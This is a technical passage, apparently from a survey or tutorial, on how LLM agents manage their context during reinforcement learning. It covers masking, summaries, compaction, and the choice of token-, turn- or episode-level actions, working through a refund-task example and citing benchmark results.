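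The refund task violates the first condition in turn 4. Two episodes can have the same context and the same reply to the customer, yet the expected reward is 0.921 if the reading that dropped out of the context was "paid" and 0 if it was "refunded". The context is therefore not Markov, because knowing that reading would improve the prediction of the reward.

Given the full history, the agent's belief about the state does not depend on the policy that chose the actions, but given only a context, it can. Suppose the agent's summaries mention the status only when it is "refunded". A summary without a status then implies "paid", and the probability of an existing refund is 0.079 instead of 0.3. The omission loses no information, provided that the agent interprets the missing status correctly in turn 3. If training changes the habit of leaving out "paid", the same summary implies something different,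 even though the environment hasn't changed. Sinha and Mahajan therefore class the problem as decentralised control, the theory of several decision makers with different information, even though there is only one agent.

They also show that some familiar facts about MDPs stop holding when the context fails the conditions above. An MDP has an optimal rule that always takes the same action in the same state, but here a rule that also depends on the step number, or one that acts at random, can do better. In their example of a random rule doing better, a process has three states and no observations, and with γ = 0.9 an agent without memory does best by choosing one of its two actions with a probability of about 0.39. Similarly, if a coding agent's context no longer shows that a command failed, a fixed rule may repeat that command indefinitely, while a random one eventually tries something else.

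### Four ways to update the context

The simplest rule, truncation, keeps the instructions and the last m turns. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, prove that a short window can be nearly enough in some environments. With rewards between −1 and 1, the part of their error bound that is due to the window is

4(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)²

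Here ρ is the number of states multiplied by the smallest probability of moving from any state to any other in one step and by the smallest probability of any observation in any state. If ρ = 0.1, lengthening the window from 10 turns to 50 makes this term about 68 times smaller. The term shrinks because the hidden state keeps changing, so older observations give less and less information about the current state.

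A refund, however, has zero probability of moving from "refunded" back to "not refunded", so ρ = 0 and the term doesn't shrink no matter how long the window is. Most facts that office agents look up are of this kind. An account number that the agent read 60 turns ago is still correct, but a 50-turn window no longer contains it.

Masking removes old tool outputs but keeps the agent's reasoning and commands in full. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) defines it as replacing the observation from turn i with a short placeholder once i < t − M, where t is the current turn and M is the number of recent observations to keep. This suits coding agents, because tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in the paper's preliminary runs. The context still grows with every turn, but more slowly. Masked facts can also survive in what the agent wrote. If it wrote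 "the order shows paid, so I will issue the refund", the payment status remains in context after the tool's output is masked. Even without that sentence, an agent that issues refunds only after reading "paid" could infer the status from its refund command.

A summary replaces whole turns, including the agent's reasoning, with new text. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' version, a model summarises 21 turns at a time and leaves the latest 10 untouched. Each new summary incorporates the previous one, which keeps the context bounded. But a detail missing from one summary will be missing from all later ones unless the agent observes it again or it remains in the untouched turns.

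External memory moves text out of the context and leaves a pointer to it. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that write tool outputs to files and keep only the file's location in the context. Unlike a summary, the file preserves the exact text. In POMDP terms, the text becomes part of the environment's state, and the agent can't observe it until it takes an action to read the file. This helps only if the agent knows it should read the file and has a turn left to do so. The refund agent already needs all four of its turns for other steps, so it would need a fifth to open the file.

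### Experiments on masking and summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking and summaries with keeping the full history. They ran a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which tests decide whether the agent's fix works. Each attempt could last 250 turns, and both methods left the last 10 turns intact. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem:

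| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

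The first four rows show no clear difference in success, given confidence intervals of about ±4 points. Costs mostly fell by around half. The last row is less favourable to both methods than the paper's conclusion suggests, with statistically significant losses of 4 points for masking and 9 for summaries.

Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. That would be a loss of information in the sense used here, since the summary would leave out evidence in the history that an approach isn't working. They didn't test this explanation directly.

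A combined method, which masked old outputs and summarised only after 43 turns, cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. Its solve rate was also 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the agent that kept its full history. This test used only 50 problems.

These results depend on the setting. When Lindenbauer and colleagues tried a different agent program, OpenHands, masking with M = 10 did much worse, and they had to raise M to 58 to match summaries. OpenHands keeps failed attempts at a command in the history, so ten turns contain less useful material. Lost observations also matter less in software work, where an agent can usually reopen a file it has forgotten, than in conversations with customers, who may state a preference only once.

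### Compaction as an action

Truncation and masking follow fixed rules, but in compaction a model chooses the words that replace its past. When the same model does the task and writes the summary, writing the summary is one of its actions. If the agent writes summary m, the result is

s′ = s

c′ = (instructions, m, the last k turns)

Writing m changes only the agent's next input, not the database or files. In effect, the agent writes its own later observation. No tool checks m, so a mistake in it appears in every later call in the same form as a fact.

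The value of a summary is the return the agent can expect after reading it. Suppose the refund agent records the status in half of its summaries, whatever the reading was. After "paid", recording it makes no difference, because the agent will issue the refund either way. After "refunded", the agent always succeeds if it recorded the status and always fails if it didn't, so recording has an advantage of 0.5 and omitting it an advantage of −0.5. Only 24% of episodes therefore provide a learning signal about what to write, and that signal arrives two turns later.

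The policy gradient covers these choices without any new theory. Sinha and Mahajan point out that the environment's state and the agent's context are Markov together, even when the context alone is not, and they derive a policy gradient from this. The probability of a trajectory includes the probability of each summary token. If the model in training writes the summaries, those terms depend on θ, so training only on the other tokens omits part of the gradient. If a separate, fixed model writes them, its probabilities drop out of the gradient, as the environment's do.

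*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent on the tokens of its own summaries. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the software prompts the agent to summarise its work so far. The agent then continues from the summary and its last two turns. This can happen at most three times per episode. Every part of the episode receives the same reward, which depends only on whether the task succeeded. The method does not reward good summaries separately, because a hand-made measure of quality might favour details that don't help the agent continue.

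In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries, with about one summary per episode.

Compaction also complicates credit assignment. It cuts an episode into segments with different contexts, and if each segment is treated as ending with the reward, early tokens appear closer to the outcome than they were. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the advantages in each segment by

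(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of trained tokens in later segments and λ is a setting that controls how quickly credit fades with distance. In these experiments γ was 1, so all of the fading came from λ. Li and colleagues describe the correction as an approximation, which they chose because an exact calculation would stop them from processing segments in parallel.

The main experiment tested two models on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Air is a fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air with a context window of 80,000 tokens, and Flash is GLM-4.7-Flash with a window of 64,000. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

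| Training | Compaction in the test | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | No | 57.8 | 18.0 | 47.3 | 14.6 |
| No reinforcement learning | Yes | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Without compaction | No | 58.3 | 20.2 | 52.5 | 16.9 |
| Without compaction | Yes | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With compaction, summary tokens left out | Yes | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
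| With compaction, summary tokens trained | Yes | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of training the summaries, which added 4.5 and 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench but only 1.9 and 1.5 on SWE-bench, where results for Air without summary training varied by 2.4 points between runs. When Flash was trained without compaction, turning compaction on lowered its success on both benchmarks, which shows that a policy does not automatically adapt to a new way of updating its context.

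Other changes mattered at least as much. For Air on SWE-bench, removing the correction for distance reduced success from 66.4% to 63.0%. Giving equal weight to each segment instead of each token reduced it to 60.0%, probably because this gave extra weight to short summaries and to episodes with many compactions.

During training, the summaries grew longer and more detailed when their tokens counted in the loss, and shorter when they did not. A language model used as a judge gave the summaries 3.52 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.30 for a model trained without compaction. The worst summaries also included false information, in addition to leaving things out. In one episode, the model trained without compaction recorded an old database failure as the current test result, although a later test had passed. The agent went on debugging a problem that no longer existed, and failed. The equivalent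 for the refund agent would be to summarise a reading of "paid" as "no refund exists".

### Progress in place of belief

In *PABU*, the agent decides at each step what to keep. Its context contains the user's request, a short description of the current stage of the task, the actions tried in that stage, the actions now available, the latest observation and a few saved ones. In each call, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, updates the stage and then chooses an action. It learns to do this from successful trajectories in which another language model has marked the stages and the observations needed later.

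The paper calls this record a belief state, but it contains no probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that progress is only approximately Markov. The record is better understood as a learned choice of f. The refund agent could reach 94% if the record contained the reading "paid", but would stay at 70% if it contained only "order checked".

On eight environments from the AgentGym collection, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same trajectories. It averaged 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for an earlier model with a reported figure. It did worse on the weather and film tasks, with success rates of 35% and 75%, compared with 60% and 90% for the earlier model.

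Most of the improvement may have come from changes to the training data. An experiment on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks measured the effects of these changes and of PABU's record separately. A model that used the full history and learned from every action in successful episodes completed 48.5% of tasks. Training it only on actions that advanced the task raised this to 80.5%, and replacing the unhelpful actions with helpful ones, instead of removing them, raised it to 84.5%. Replacing the full history with the record then raised it to 90.0% and halved the number of input tokens. The record accounts for 5.5 of the 41.5 percentage points gained.

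The information the agent needed to keep also varied by task. In Wordle, it needed its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. In ALFWorld, it needed to know what it had already tried but could often do without old observations. A fixed rule such as masking, which always keeps actions and drops old observations, would suit ALFWorld better than Wordle.

### A bound on the value a summary loses

Jeong and colleagues' MaxIM method starts from a mathematical limit on how much return a summary can cost. Let z be the summary and Y the task-relevant facts that the agent is trying to track, such as the answers to later questions. The theorem makes three assumptions:

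- Given Y and the agent's action, the rest of the history does not affect the expected reward, the next value of Y or the next observation.
- The summary depends on Y only through the history, so its author cannot look at hidden answers.
- The agent acts on the summary and recent observations, without any other access to Y.

If every reward lies between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ, then

E|V\*(h) − V\*(z)| ≤ √2 · Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² · √(maxₖ I(Yₖ; Hₖ | zₖ))

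V\* is the value of the best possible policy given the available information. The term I(Y; H | z) is the lost information, meaning how much the full history would still reduce uncertainty about Y once the summary is known. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound uses the largest loss at any step (strictly, the smallest number that no step's loss exceeds).

The proof compares the belief about Y given the history with the belief given the summary. If the two beliefs are close, they predict similar rewards and observations for any action. The loss from an error in predicting the future is at most about the largest possible return, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the errors over all later steps gives the other. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance between the two beliefs in terms of the lost information.

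In the refund task after turn 2, Y is whether a refund exists. (The cache no longer matters, because the agent won't read it again.) Without the reading, the uncertainty about Y is

−0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.61 nats

With the reading, the average uncertainty is about 0.21 nats. All of it comes from the episodes that show "paid", since "refunded" leaves no doubt. A summary that omits the status, and is all the agent has left of turn 2, therefore loses about 0.40 nats. With γ = 0.9 and Rₘₐₓ = 1, the bound is

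1.414 / 0.01 × √0.40 ≈ 90

The true loss is 0.24 in success probability, or 0.9 × 0.24 ≈ 0.22 in discounted value because the reward arrives one turn later. The bound is therefore about 400 times too large. It also exceeds any possible loss, since every return lies between −10 and 10 with these rewards and this discount, and two values can differ by at most 20. The bound falls below 20 only if the summary loses less than 0.02 nats.

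Most of the excess in the general bound comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)² = 100, which allows for mistakes and large rewards at every step. The refund task has only one affected decision and one reward. Comparing the two beliefs directly at that decision limits the loss to about 0.30, which is close to the actual loss. When γ = 1, the general bound is infinite.

The bound can still guide the choice of training objective. It shows that a summary does no harm if it keeps all the information about Y, however much else it omits. This favours keeping task-relevant facts over reproducing the history faithfully. It also suggests a training signal available at every step, namely how well a model can predict Y from the summary.

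The bound doesn't show which of two imperfect summaries is better. Suppose a different tool moved the refund agent's belief from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.45. The agent should issue the refund in both cases, so forgetting the reading would not lower its success rate. But the summary would lose about 0.08 nats, and the bound would be about 40. *Learning to Decide with Just Enough* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the best action probabilities with and without the full context. In this example, the difference is zero. However, this measure becomes infinite when the summary rules out an action that the full context requires, even if choosing another action would make little difference to the outcome.

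A summary rarely loses a fact like the order status for lack of space, but the agent has to learn that the fact is worth including. Jeong and colleagues show that a summary of K tokens can carry at most K ln|V| + ln 2 nats, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, one token can carry more than 11 nats, while the missing reading of the order status is worth only 0.40 nats.

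MaxIM rewards summaries that make later answers easier to predict, using a critic that sees those answers during training. A second reward favours claims that the previous summary or the latest text supports, since a model rewarded only for prediction might invent plausible details. In the reading test, the model answered multiple-choice questions on 338 papers from its final 500-token summary. It could decline to answer, and lost a third of a point for each wrong answer. MaxIM scored 66.4%, compared with 54.4% for training on the task reward alone and 31.3% for the untrained model. Without the second reward, MaxIM's score fell to 51.5%. The training signal clearly helped, although the size of the bound is almost useless for predicting the size of the gain.

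In conversations, an assistant sometimes did worse with a summary than without one. Another language model rated user satisfaction at 8.58 out of 10 when the assistant saw only the latest messages. Summaries trained on the task reward alone lowered the rating by 0.30, while MaxIM raised it by 0.05. Jeong and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to assistants that acted on false claims in their summaries. The theorem doesn't cover this harm, because V\*(z) assumes an agent that makes the best possible use of its summary, including knowing when to distrust it.

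### Would longer windows solve the problem?

This limitation may be temporary, because a context window long enough to hold the whole history removes this second source of partial observation. Some models accept a million tokens, and the refund task needs only 1,000. A longer window doesn't remove the first source, however, so the refund agent would still fail 6% of the time because of the cache.

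Even when a fact fits in the window, a model may overlook it and act as if f had removed it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a standard test of long contexts, but not the newer OOLONG-synth. It also notes that a model reading a very long document in one call can lose track of some relevant items. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions, but all did much worse on harder tasks of the same length. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that fitting the text into the window is only part of the difficulty.

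In agent tasks, long contexts usually come with many steps, so a decline late in an episode could be due to the context length or the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) therefore separates the two. A better long-context model would not necessarily fix an agent whose small errors accumulate from step to step.

Direct comparisons give mixed results. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a million-token window and thinking on, did best with its full history, but at more than twice the cost. Li and colleagues trained Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, and it solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench problems. The CompactionRL model solved 66.4% with half the window, although its three compactions allowed up to 320,000 tokens of work in total. When they gave this model the long window and turned compaction off, its success rate fell to 61.8%.

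## Tokens, turns and episodes as actions

The context determines what the model can read when it makes a decision, but not how much of its output counts as one decision. In the refund task, the agent writes 1,000 tokens over four turns. It makes 1,000 decisions if an action is one token, four if an action is one response, and one if an action covers the whole attempt.

| | Token | Turn | Episode |
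|---|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Before each token the model writes | At each call to the model | Once, when the task arrives |
| Action set | The vocabulary | Every possible response | Every possible plan for the task |
| Transition | The token joins the response; after the last token of a turn, the environment also replies | The environment processes the response and replies | The whole attempt runs and ends |
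| Horizon | Number of tokens the model writes | Number of turns | 1 |
| Refund task | 1,000 decisions | 4 decisions | 1 decision |

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes reasoning in a single response as a token-level MDP and multi-turn tasks as a turn-level POMDP. It also places segments, which are parts of a response, between tokens and turns. In one setup the survey cites, agents working on SWE-bench software problems averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. Any of those tokens that came from the environment are not decisions at any level.

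### A token, a response or a plan

When each token is an action, the state must also include the unfinished response. Suppose two episodes have identical databases, but in each the agent has half-written a command to refund a different order. The same closing token would then refund different orders, so a state without the partial response would not determine the token's effect.

Most token-level transitions only append a token, as 996 of the 1,000 do in the refund task. Tokens 300, 500 and 900 end the first three turns and each bring in a block of environment text, and token 1,000 ends the episode. The agent's belief that a refund exists therefore stays at 0.3 until token 500, when the tool's reading arrives. Li and colleagues argue in their Turn-PPO paper that this mixture of transitions makes a critic harder to train.

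*VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training agents that use tools, gives each tool its own end markers, so the last token of a turn also identifies the tool to run.

At turn level, one call to the model is one action. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this definition in their training method, *CAPO*, and point out that the environment changes only after a complete response. Every transition then has the same form, but the action set is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 300 tokens. The model generates a response and computes its probability one token at a time, so it never has to list them all.

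At the episode level, the task is treated as a one-step choice, called a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees the instruction, acts once and receives a reward. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, note that a task with a single response is a contextual bandit if the complete response is the action. A maths question is an example, because the model writes everything that comes after the question.

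A trajectory with several turns cannot be treated as a single action, because the environment produces part of it. Under the best plan for the refund task, trajectories in which the tool shows "refunded" always succeed, while those in which it shows "paid" succeed 92.1% of the time. If the whole trajectory were an action, the agent could do better by choosing one that contained "refunded", but the agent does not control what the tool shows.

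The one-step description becomes exact if the action is a plan that fixes a response for every history that could arise. For example, a plan might issue the refund after "paid" and leave the order alone after "refunded". One can imagine the model drawing all these responses before the episode begins. The environment's replies then determine which responses the agent uses, and only those appear in the trajectory. In practice, the model samples each response only when the episode reaches the corresponding history, but each trajectory has the same probability either way.

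### Why the exact gradient is the same

Let response aₜ consist of the tokens aₜ,₁, aₜ,₂ and so on, and let aₜ,<ᵢ stand for the tokens before the i-th. The model's probability for the response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

π(aₜ | hₜ) = Πᵢ π(aₜ,ᵢ | hₜ, aₜ,<ᵢ)

If a response consists of two words and an end marker, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36.

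The probability of the whole trajectory τ also includes the environment's contributions:

p(τ) = p(o₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · Πₜ P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Substituting the token product for each π(aₜ | hₜ) changes how one writes p(τ), but not its value. Let R(τ) be the expected reward for the trajectory, averaged over anything that remains hidden, such as an earlier refund. The objective is then the same in all three descriptions:

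J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ), summed over all trajectories

As in the earlier derivation of the policy gradient, the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ, which leaves

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ] = E[ R(τ) Σₜ Σᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ,ᵢ | hₜ, aₜ,<ᵢ) ]

For the refund task, the sum has 1,000 terms when each token is an action. Grouping the terms by turn gives four, and grouping them by episode gives one. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the token-level and turn-level descriptions are equivalent, and the same product extends the result to episodes.

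The result depends on several conditions:

- The return is undiscounted (γ = 1). Discounting once per token and once per turn would define different objectives.
- Episodes stop under identical rules in every description.
- Each turn-level action corresponds to exactly one sequence of tokens.
- The environment does not intervene in the middle of a response.
- The environment and the reward do not depend on θ. This fails if the model in training also plays the customer or grades the result.

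Stopping rules are easy to get wrong because the refund agent has two limits, four turns and 1,000 tokens. Suppose its third response runs to 450 tokens instead of 400. Only 50 tokens remain for a 100-token reply, so the reply is cut short and the episode fails. A turn-level description that counted only turns would let the agent finish and could record a success. Ren and colleagues avoid this by including the remaining budget in the history and applying the same forced stops at both levels.

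The condition on token sequences rules out defining the action as text. A tokenizer might represent "refund" as one token or as "ref" followed by "und", and the probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all such divisions. The product above gives the probability of only one of them.

The equivalence may seem surprising because the advantages differ between levels. Suppose the refund agent has read "paid", and one token in its next response determines whether it issues the refund. Each choice has probability 0.5, and nothing else in the response affects the outcome. Issuing succeeds with probability 0.921 and not issuing with probability 0.079, so issuing has an advantage of 0.421. At turn level, all 400 tokens of the response receive this advantage, whereas at token level only the deciding token does and the other 399 receive zero.

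The exact gradients still agree, because the contributions of the other 399 tokens average to zero over all the responses the model could write. In a finite batch of episodes, these contributions do not cancel completely and add noise to the gradient estimate. The practical differences between the three descriptions therefore come from how an algorithm estimates advantages, whether it discounts, and how it limits each update.

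### Responses and executed commands

The environment usually parses a response and carries out only part of it. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as

u = φ(a)

where a is the full response, φ is the parser and u is the executed command. The policy gives probabilities to responses, while the environment reacts to commands.

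The action has to be the full response because the reasoning in it can determine the command. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on text games, divides each response into reasoning and an executable action but uses the full response as the turn-level action. The game processes only the executable part. But suppose the refund agent decides in its reasoning whether to issue a refund, then always writes the matching command. Given the reasoning, the command has probability 1, and the gradient of its log-probability is zero. The whole learning signal is in the reasoning tokens, so training only on the command would teach the agent nothing about when to issue a refund.

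Reasoning tokens and action tokens can both count as actions without deserving equal credit. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) criticises existing training methods for not distinguishing the two when they assign credit.

Two responses can also parse to the same command. "I'll refund this now" and "The order shows paid, so a refund is due" might both precede an identical refund call. The probability of the command is the sum over all responses that produce it:

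P(u | h) = Σ π(a | h), over all a with φ(a) = u

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because too many responses lead to the same command. Training does not need it, since

∇ log P(u | h) = E[ ∇ log π(a | h) | φ(a) = u ]

If a response's wording affects only which command it gives, the gradient for a sampled response is an unbiased but noisier estimate of the gradient for that command.

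Responses with the same command are interchangeable only if they also lead to the same future. Wording often has other effects, such as preserving a reading that later drops out of the context. Length can also change what happens next. A 400-token and a 450-token version of the third response would both issue the refund, but only the shorter one would leave enough tokens for the reply.

The distinction also affects measures of uncertainty. If a model always issues the refund but chooses among eight equally likely phrasings, its entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats over responses and zero over commands. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* uses the improbability of a response to estimate how much the decision it expresses matters, so its supporting proof has to assume a limit on how much wording can vary among responses with the same command.

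A malformed command is also an action. The parser finds nothing to run, so the database stays the same, but the agent receives an error message and uses up a turn. In *ECHO* (2026), a training method for agents that work in a command-line terminal, the software returns a warning when it cannot parse a tool call. If the refund agent garbles its command in turn 2, it has no turn left to read the order again, and its best remaining plan is to issue the refund without checking it. The error lowers its chance of success from 94% to 70%, so the outcome reward already penalises it. Some methods add a separate penalty. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, for example, subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action.

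Some software might instead discard malformed responses and sample again until one parses. The agent then acts with the probabilities

π(a | h) / P(valid | h)

which are higher than the model's own. Training on the surviving responses as if the model had produced them at the first attempt gives the wrong gradient, because P(valid | h) also depends on θ. Recording every failed attempt as an action avoids the problem.

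A response can contain several tool calls. In *Agent Lightning*, a training framework, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define an action as all the tokens from one call to the model. Parallel tool calls in one response are therefore one action, their results form one observation, and no call can depend on another's result. If the refund agent requested the order status and issued the refund in the same response, it would save a turn but have to choose before seeing the result. Its success rate would be at most 70%, the same as if it never checked the status. If both calls access the same record, the transition also has to specify the order in which they run.

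The model ends a turn by choosing an end marker as it chooses any other token, so the marker is part of the action. In the earlier example, leaving out the marker would raise the product from 0.36 to 0.45, the probability that a response begins with those two words. Excluding the marker from training would also give the model no direct signal about when to stop. Wang and Ammanabrolu attach each turn's reward to the marker because it completes the action.

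The model can also end the episode, for example by sending a final reply, which is an ordinary action that leads to a final state. When a limit ends the episode, the model does not choose to stop. Ren and colleagues note that a forced stop multiplies the trajectory's probability by 1 and adds nothing to the gradient. The agent can still learn to avoid such stops, because it chose the tokens that used up the budget.

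### Why training masks environment tokens

The training loss includes only the tokens the model generated. The software usually passes the whole episode through the model, which assigns a probability to every token, including those in tool results. The probabilities for tool-result tokens are the model's predictions of what the tool would return. They did not produce the result, so they do not appear in p(τ), and their gradients do not belong in the policy gradient.

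Training therefore uses a mask, a list with 1 for each token the model chose and 0 for every other token. The loss is

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ Aⱼ log π(yⱼ | context before yⱼ)

where yⱼ is a token in the record, mⱼ is its mask value and Aⱼ is its advantage. Masking a token does not hide it. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, the results stay in the context so that later turns can use them, but they do not enter the loss or the probability ratios.

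Without the mask, training would apply advantages to the tool's readings as if the model had chosen them. Suppose the agent follows the best plan in the refund task. With the average success rate of 0.94 as the baseline, "refunded" gets an advantage of 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 and "paid" gets 0.921 − 0.94 ≈ −0.02. Every update then pushes the model towards predicting "refunded", however often it already does so. The tool still returns "refunded" 24% of the time, and the agent's chance of success does not improve.

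In practice the effects can be worse. *ReToolSQL* warns that a model trained this way would memorise database contents. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on stopping unpromising attempts early, reports large gradient spikes when the environment returns unexpected text. Because the mistake may not cause an error message, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends building the mask during the episode and checking that it is as long as the record and includes at least one of the model's tokens.

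Predicting environment text can still be a useful separate objective. Before reinforcement learning, models often learn to imitate successful trajectories, usually with observations masked during this stage too. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) removed that mask and trained models to predict terminal outputs as well as actions. They then put models trained with and without the mask through the same reinforcement learning, with observations masked as usual.

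The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were mixed. A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 7.2% of single attempts with observation training and 5.6% without it. A model with 8 billion parameters succeeded on fewer single attempts with observation training (11.0%) than without it (12.3%), but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts with the training (27.0%) than without it (23.6%).

During reinforcement learning, *ECHO* adds a loss that trains the model to predict the environment. This loss encourages accurate predictions whether or not the episode succeeded. It can compete with the policy gradient, so its weight has to be small. *ECHO* uses 0.05 and reports that at 0.2, agents could collapse into producing predictable but useless terminal output.

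### One sequence or separate calls

The simplest way to store an episode is to append every response and observation to one sequence, then mask the observations. This works if the model's context also grew by appending, because each token in the record then follows the same text as when the model chose it.

If the software rewrites the context, a single sequence no longer matches the model's input. Suppose the software removes the tool's output after turn 2, and the agent issues the refund in turn 3 without knowing that the tool showed "refunded". A record that still contained the output would give the probability of issuing a refund after seeing "refunded", which is a decision the agent never made.

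*Agent-R1*, a training framework, stores each turn separately. In the formulation of Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), a record contains the model's input, its response, the environment's feedback, the reward and the next input. The environment constructs the next input from all earlier records:

cₜ₊₁ = C(z₁, …, zₜ)

where z is a record and C is a rule that can append, select or summarise. Appending everything is one special case.

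Agent-R1's *Step-level MDP*, a page in the project's documentation, calls this input the state and says that the MDP remains valid however the environment rewrites the input, provided that the transition is well defined. An input that has lost the reading from turn 2 does not meet that condition, because it is no longer Markov. The policy gradient is still correct, because it depends only on the probability of each response given the input the model received. But a critic given the same input can predict only an average over what the lost reading might have been.

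Agent Lightning also separates the calls, but leaves the construction of inputs to the agent's own code. In Luo and colleagues' example, an agent answers questions by searching. In the first call, the model reads the question and writes a search query. In the second, it reads the question and the retrieved passages and writes an answer. Training uses two transitions, each with an input, an output and a reward, and does not depend on how the code built the inputs. If one model plays several roles, developers can train it on the calls from only some of those roles. In the current version, every call in an episode receives the same final return.

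| | One appended sequence | Agent-R1 | Agent Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of storage | The episode | One turn | One call to the model |
| What builds the next input | Appending | A rule in the environment | The agent's code |
| Where environment text appears | Between responses, masked | In the input | In the input |
| Tokens processed for the refund task | 1,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 |

The last row counts only the agent's own tokens and assumes that each input contains all earlier responses. Storing the turns separately then means processing 300, 500, 900 and 1,000 tokens in the four turns, because each turn repeats the earlier text. With 64 turns of equal length, the total would be about 32 times that of a single sequence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and suggest sharing the computation for repeated text.

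Luo and colleagues object that masking ties the training code to the agent's logic, complicates debugging and produces very long sequences. They also argue that it disrupts the continuity of tokens that models rely on to track position. This last objection is weak for an agent whose context grew by appending, because the model saw the same tokens in the same positions when it acted. Training on one sequence then gives the same gradient as training on separate calls, provided that both sum the token terms with the same weights. Averaging within each response would make the gradients differ, because each token in the 100-token reply would count four times as much as a token in the 400-token turn.

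Records that store turns separately can also be inaccurate. Cheng and colleagues warn about systems that save a conversation as text and convert it back into tokens for training. The new tokens may differ from the ones the model chose, which shifts the boundaries of actions, misaligns the mask and changes the probabilities. Keeping the original tokens avoids this problem, whether turns are stored separately or as a single sequence.

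## The reward and its discounting

Describing a task by tokens, turns or whole episodes gives the same exact gradient only if all three descriptions use the same undiscounted reward. This condition often fails in practice. A reward can depend on events that the state does not record, and training software can assign it in more than one place. A discount factor that has little effect when applied per turn can remove almost all of the reward when applied per token.

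### What the reward depends on

Some rewards depend only on the environment's final state. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents in AppWorld, where unit tests hidden from the agent check that state. A task counts as complete only if every test passes.

Other rewards depend only on the final answer. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a reward for answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

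A reward can also depend on the whole transcript. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common rule that takes the lower of an accuracy score and a format score, so one formatting error anywhere in the episode reduces the reward to 0. *PI-Mem* (2026), a method for reasoning over very long texts, adds a bonus for finishing early:

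R = r_acc + λ (K − k) / (K − 1)

Here r_acc is the reward for accuracy, k is the number of turns used, K is the maximum and λ sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus is added to the accuracy reward, a quick wrong answer earns it too.

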